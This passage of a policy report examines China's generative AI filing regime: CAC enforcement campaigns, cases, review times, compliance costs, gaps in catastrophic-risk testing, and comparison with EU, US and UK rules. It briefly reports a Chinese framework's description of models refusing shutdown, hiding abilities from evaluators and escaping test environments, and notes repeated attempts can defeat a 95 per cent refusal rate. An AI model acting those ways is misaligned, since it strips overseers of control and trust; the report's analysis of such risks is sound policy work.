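The 2025 campaign lasted three months. The first phase targeted missing labels and illegal AI applications, including services without a filing or registration. The second targeted impersonation, rumours and pornography, as China Daily (2025) reported. In the first phase, officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

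The CAC launched a larger campaign in April 2026. Its first-phase results, reported in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), list failure to file or register first among the targets. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content and acted against 26,000 accounts. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, but the CAC did not say how many products were in each category.

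The 14,000 products were almost nine times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of June, but the CAC's count includes AI agents, which users can create in large numbers on a single platform, and products with violations unrelated to filing. The comparison therefore does not show that most Chinese AI services were operating illegally.

The second phase focused on content. Officials removed 5.61 million items and dealt with about 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The CAC described seven types of violation, which ranged from fake disaster footage to sexual material in AI agents' conversations and did not include failure to file.

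### Individual cases

Official figures therefore cannot show how many actions were for missing filings and how many were for content. Individual cases give some indication, but the CAC chooses which ones to publicise.

The CAC's September 2026 notice describes ten cases, two of them about generative AI. The Jiangsu company that relayed questions to other companies' models broke only the assessment rules and received a warning. A Sichuan company skipped the assessment for a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, and also failed to label its AI-generated text and images. Officials ordered it to take the mini-program offline. According to the notice, they fined neither company.

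Cases from Chongqing also involve content. In December 2025 officials there penalised an AI platform whose chatbot had generated banned material and whose operator lacked the required moderation systems, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Regulators there penalised four other providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

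These cases fit the Fangda lawyers' assessment that an unfiled service is most likely to be taken down if it has many users or generates illegal content. A small service with harmless output breaks the same rule but probably faces less risk.

Court cases have also been about content. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company had only connected its website to another firm's model, but the court treated it as a provider of generative AI. The court cited the Interim Measures and found that the company should have offered a complaints channel, warned users about infringement and labelled the images. It refused to order the company to delete training data because the company had not trained the model. The Fangda lawyers also mention the prosecution of the founder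 of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic content.

### App stores

App stores can stop an unfiled service before it reaches many users. Apple removed ChatGPT-related apps from its store in July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei added a specific check for generative AI filings and labels to its store's review, according to the CAC's first-phase results.

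These checks probably matter more to an ordinary app developer than the small chance of a warning from the CAC. They are less effective against websites, which don't need a store's approval. Both the Jiangsu company and the operators punished in 2024 for offering ChatGPT ran websites.

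## Whether the regime slows Chinese AI or reduces its risks

Filing delays a company's first launch by some months, but there is little evidence that it slows China's leading developers. There is even less evidence that it reduces catastrophic risks, because companies do not have to test for them.

### How long the review takes

Qian estimates that a filing typically takes two to five months and a registration two to three, though cases vary a lot. In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average filing time had fallen from four months to two because staff had begun to guide applicants one by one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

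Beijing's figure probably understates how long filing takes. An average of completed filings leaves out companies that are still waiting or have given up, and the figure may also exclude the weeks a company spends on its own tests before it applies. Officials who compete for AI companies also have a reason to advertise a quick service.

The review adds to development time because a company has to finish its model before submitting it. Review alone could account for most of the three-month lag between the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the jump in registrations, but companies also needed time to build their apps, and the lists don't show how much each contributed.

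Newcomers bear most of the delay. Established developers have released successive versions under a single entry, so they seem to wait only once per model family. Pi and colleagues found that DeepSeek was in the separate algorithm registry by June 2024, seven months before it released R1. Nothing in the lists suggests that officials demand a new filing for every version. If they did, a two-month review would seriously handicap a company that releases a model every few months.

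### Compliance costs and small companies

The basic tests don't require much labor. To check the minimum samples by hand, a company has to judge 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At a minute each, that is about 93 hours of work. Writing 3,000 test questions at five minutes each would take another 250 hours, so one person could do both jobs in about nine weeks. These timings are illustrative and leave out the keyword library, data records, legal advice and any retesting.

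Most of these costs are the same for a start-up as for Tencent, so they take a larger share of a start-up's budget. Some do depend on size. For example, the criteria tie the number of monitoring staff to the scale of the service.

Independent estimates of the full cost are hard to find, and NetEase has an interest in making the work sound demanding. Pi and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the organisations in the algorithm registry had a single entry, while Tencent had 33 and ByteDance 23. Many small companies evidently manage algorithm filing, but it is the easier procedure, and the registry does not show who was put off applying.

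Local subsidies offset some of the burden, and a company that qualifies could profit from filing. Besides the rewards for generative AI filings, Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. Qian notes that MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, less than the largest filing reward of 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

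The money does not help every company, though. A company has to pay for the tests and stay in business while it waits for approval before it can collect a reward for filing. The richest cities also pay the most, so a start-up in a poorer province faces the same requirements with less help.

### Political tuning

Critics can also argue that training a model to give politically acceptable answers makes it worse. This is clearly true for users who want frank answers about Chinese politics and history. But to show that filing slows Chinese AI, critics would have to show that this training also damages other abilities, such as mathematics and programming.

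Such damage is possible, since training a model for one task can make it worse at others, but it is probably small. The annotation standard recommends that safety examples make up at least 3 per cent of the total, and most of the risks they cover are not political. Filtering the training data could matter more, but sources of code and mathematics are unlikely to exceed the limit on banned content.

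A proper test would compare two models that differ only in their political tuning. Developers could run this test, but they have little reason to publish a result that might embarrass the regulator.

### Is the system lenient in practice?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese AI regulation is lenient in practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that her article in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law* attributes the character of the rules to the government's many roles. The government makes AI policy and regulates AI companies, but it also invests in them, supplies them and buys from them, so it has a lot to lose by holding them back.

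The softening of the Interim Measures, the rewards for filing and the mild penalties all fit this account.

Some developers have praised the system too. Zhu and colleagues, who include employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba, wrote in *Science* that China's rules had fostered an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment". They also called for a single AI law to make the rules clearer. That request is more informative than their praise, because companies that need the CAC's approval are unlikely to criticize the agency in print.

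Leniency towards violators does not help a company that follows the rules, however. It still waits for its filing number.

The performance of Chinese models is better evidence that the wait does limited harm. Independent assessments put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The review takes two to five months, but it probably doesn't explain much of that gap, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading developers publish model weights, which they can probably do without filing. Later versions also seem to avoid the wait.

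The filing requirement could still slow Chinese developers by a smaller amount. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so it is hard to tell how much further along they would be without the requirement.

The rising number of filings does not settle the question either, because the CAC does not publish rejections and subsidies encourage extra filings. The rule also covers the whole mainland, so researchers have no similar group of companies outside it for comparison. Beijing's faster procedure might allow a partial test. If review time affects launches, they should have risen more in Beijing than in provinces where reviews stayed slow. Researchers would need review times from those provinces to check this.

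### Catastrophic risks in the assessment

Zhang and colleagues count an AI incident as a catastrophe if it could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They focus on the risks that someone uses AI to build weapons of mass destruction or that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

TC260-003, issued in 2024, tells companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But none of these dangers is among the 31 risks that companies test for. The passage is in chapter 4, and the security assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so companies don't have to report on it. SAMR dropped the passage from the 2025 national standard.

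The existing tests could still catch some dangerous answers. A company might include a question about nerve gas under terrorism, but no rule requires it to. The pass mark is also too low to prevent dangerous answers reliably. If a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

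Refusal tests also don't measure a model's capabilities. A model may be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuse to do so. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The timing of the filing leaves another gap. Companies file before launching a service to the public, but the Interim Measures exempt earlier development and internal use, when a model could already be stolen or escape the company's control.

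### Could officials add the missing tests?

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, said in the talk *AI Policy in China* that regulators had so far focused on social stability and data security. Ng thought they could redirect the algorithm registry and the self-assessments towards the risks of the most advanced models if they became concerned about those risks.

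Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that regulators should require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. They think the numerical pass marks in the national standard show that Chinese regulators are willing to set technical limits.

This argument has some force because officials already have test accounts and can hold up a launch. They extended the procedure in 2025 by adding content labels. State-affiliated bodies also have some of the expertise. In November 2025 one such body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from the models.

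But testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is much harder than checking for banned content. Specialists have to write hazardous questions, keep them secret and measure how much the model helps a novice. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can verify even the documents they receive now.

Developers have also done little of this work in public. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not released the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five of the 17 other signatories had also broken that promise.

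Concordia tests models itself, outside the filing system. Its platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform includes American models, so the rise does not show whether filing reduces risk. The platform does mean that officials would not have to invent such tests from scratch.

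### Ethics review and the safety frameworks

Ethics review can add a check during development, before the filing requirement applies. Under trial measures that the science ministry and other bodies brought into force in December 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also re-examine certain projects, including models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. However, the measures set no technical tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

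TC260 has dealt with those dangers mainly in its AI safety governance frameworks, which it has issued every year since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more concrete. It describes models that have refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from evaluators and broken out of test environments into real systems. It calls for shared norms on catastrophic risks and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

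The framework does not bind companies. But regulators can use it as a yardstick, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Officials have used guidance this way before. TC260-003 was only a technical document, but they made it the benchmark for filing.

There are some signs that Chinese standards work is turning to frontier risks. A new AI safety standards group met for the first time on 31 March under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. But the 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, and the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law creates no legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

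China presents this work in its diplomacy as a contribution to global rules. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the frameworks as carrying out the country's Global AI Governance Initiative.

### Comparison with the EU, the United States and Britain

The EU and California ask developers about catastrophic risks but do not make them wait for approval.

| | China's filing | EU rules for general-purpose models | United States |
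|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Required in practice | Not required | No general federal requirement, and none under California's law |
| What developers test | 31 risks, mainly banned content, discrimination and violations of rights | For the most powerful models: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | In California, catastrophic risks, by methods the developer chooses |
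| What the public sees | Basic details of the service and its provider | A summary of the training data | In California, the developer's safety framework |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The four risks in the table come from a voluntary code of practice, but developers of powerful models who do not sign it must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act.

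The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer in California can launch a model before any official has looked at its tests. Chinese officials look at the tests before launch, but those tests leave out the worst dangers. A regulator that combined the two approaches would need the power to delay a launch and staff who could judge the test results.

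China also publishes far less about algorithms than Britain, whose register covers tools used by public bodies rather than companies' products. British departments must explain what each tool does, how it works and what effects it may have, and anyone can search the entries online. The CAC releases its algorithm lists as Word files that readers have to compile themselves.

The British register had only about 80 records by 2025, and no regulator checks an entry before a department uses the tool. But the CAC could publish more, such as each model's test scores, and still refuse the models that fail its review.
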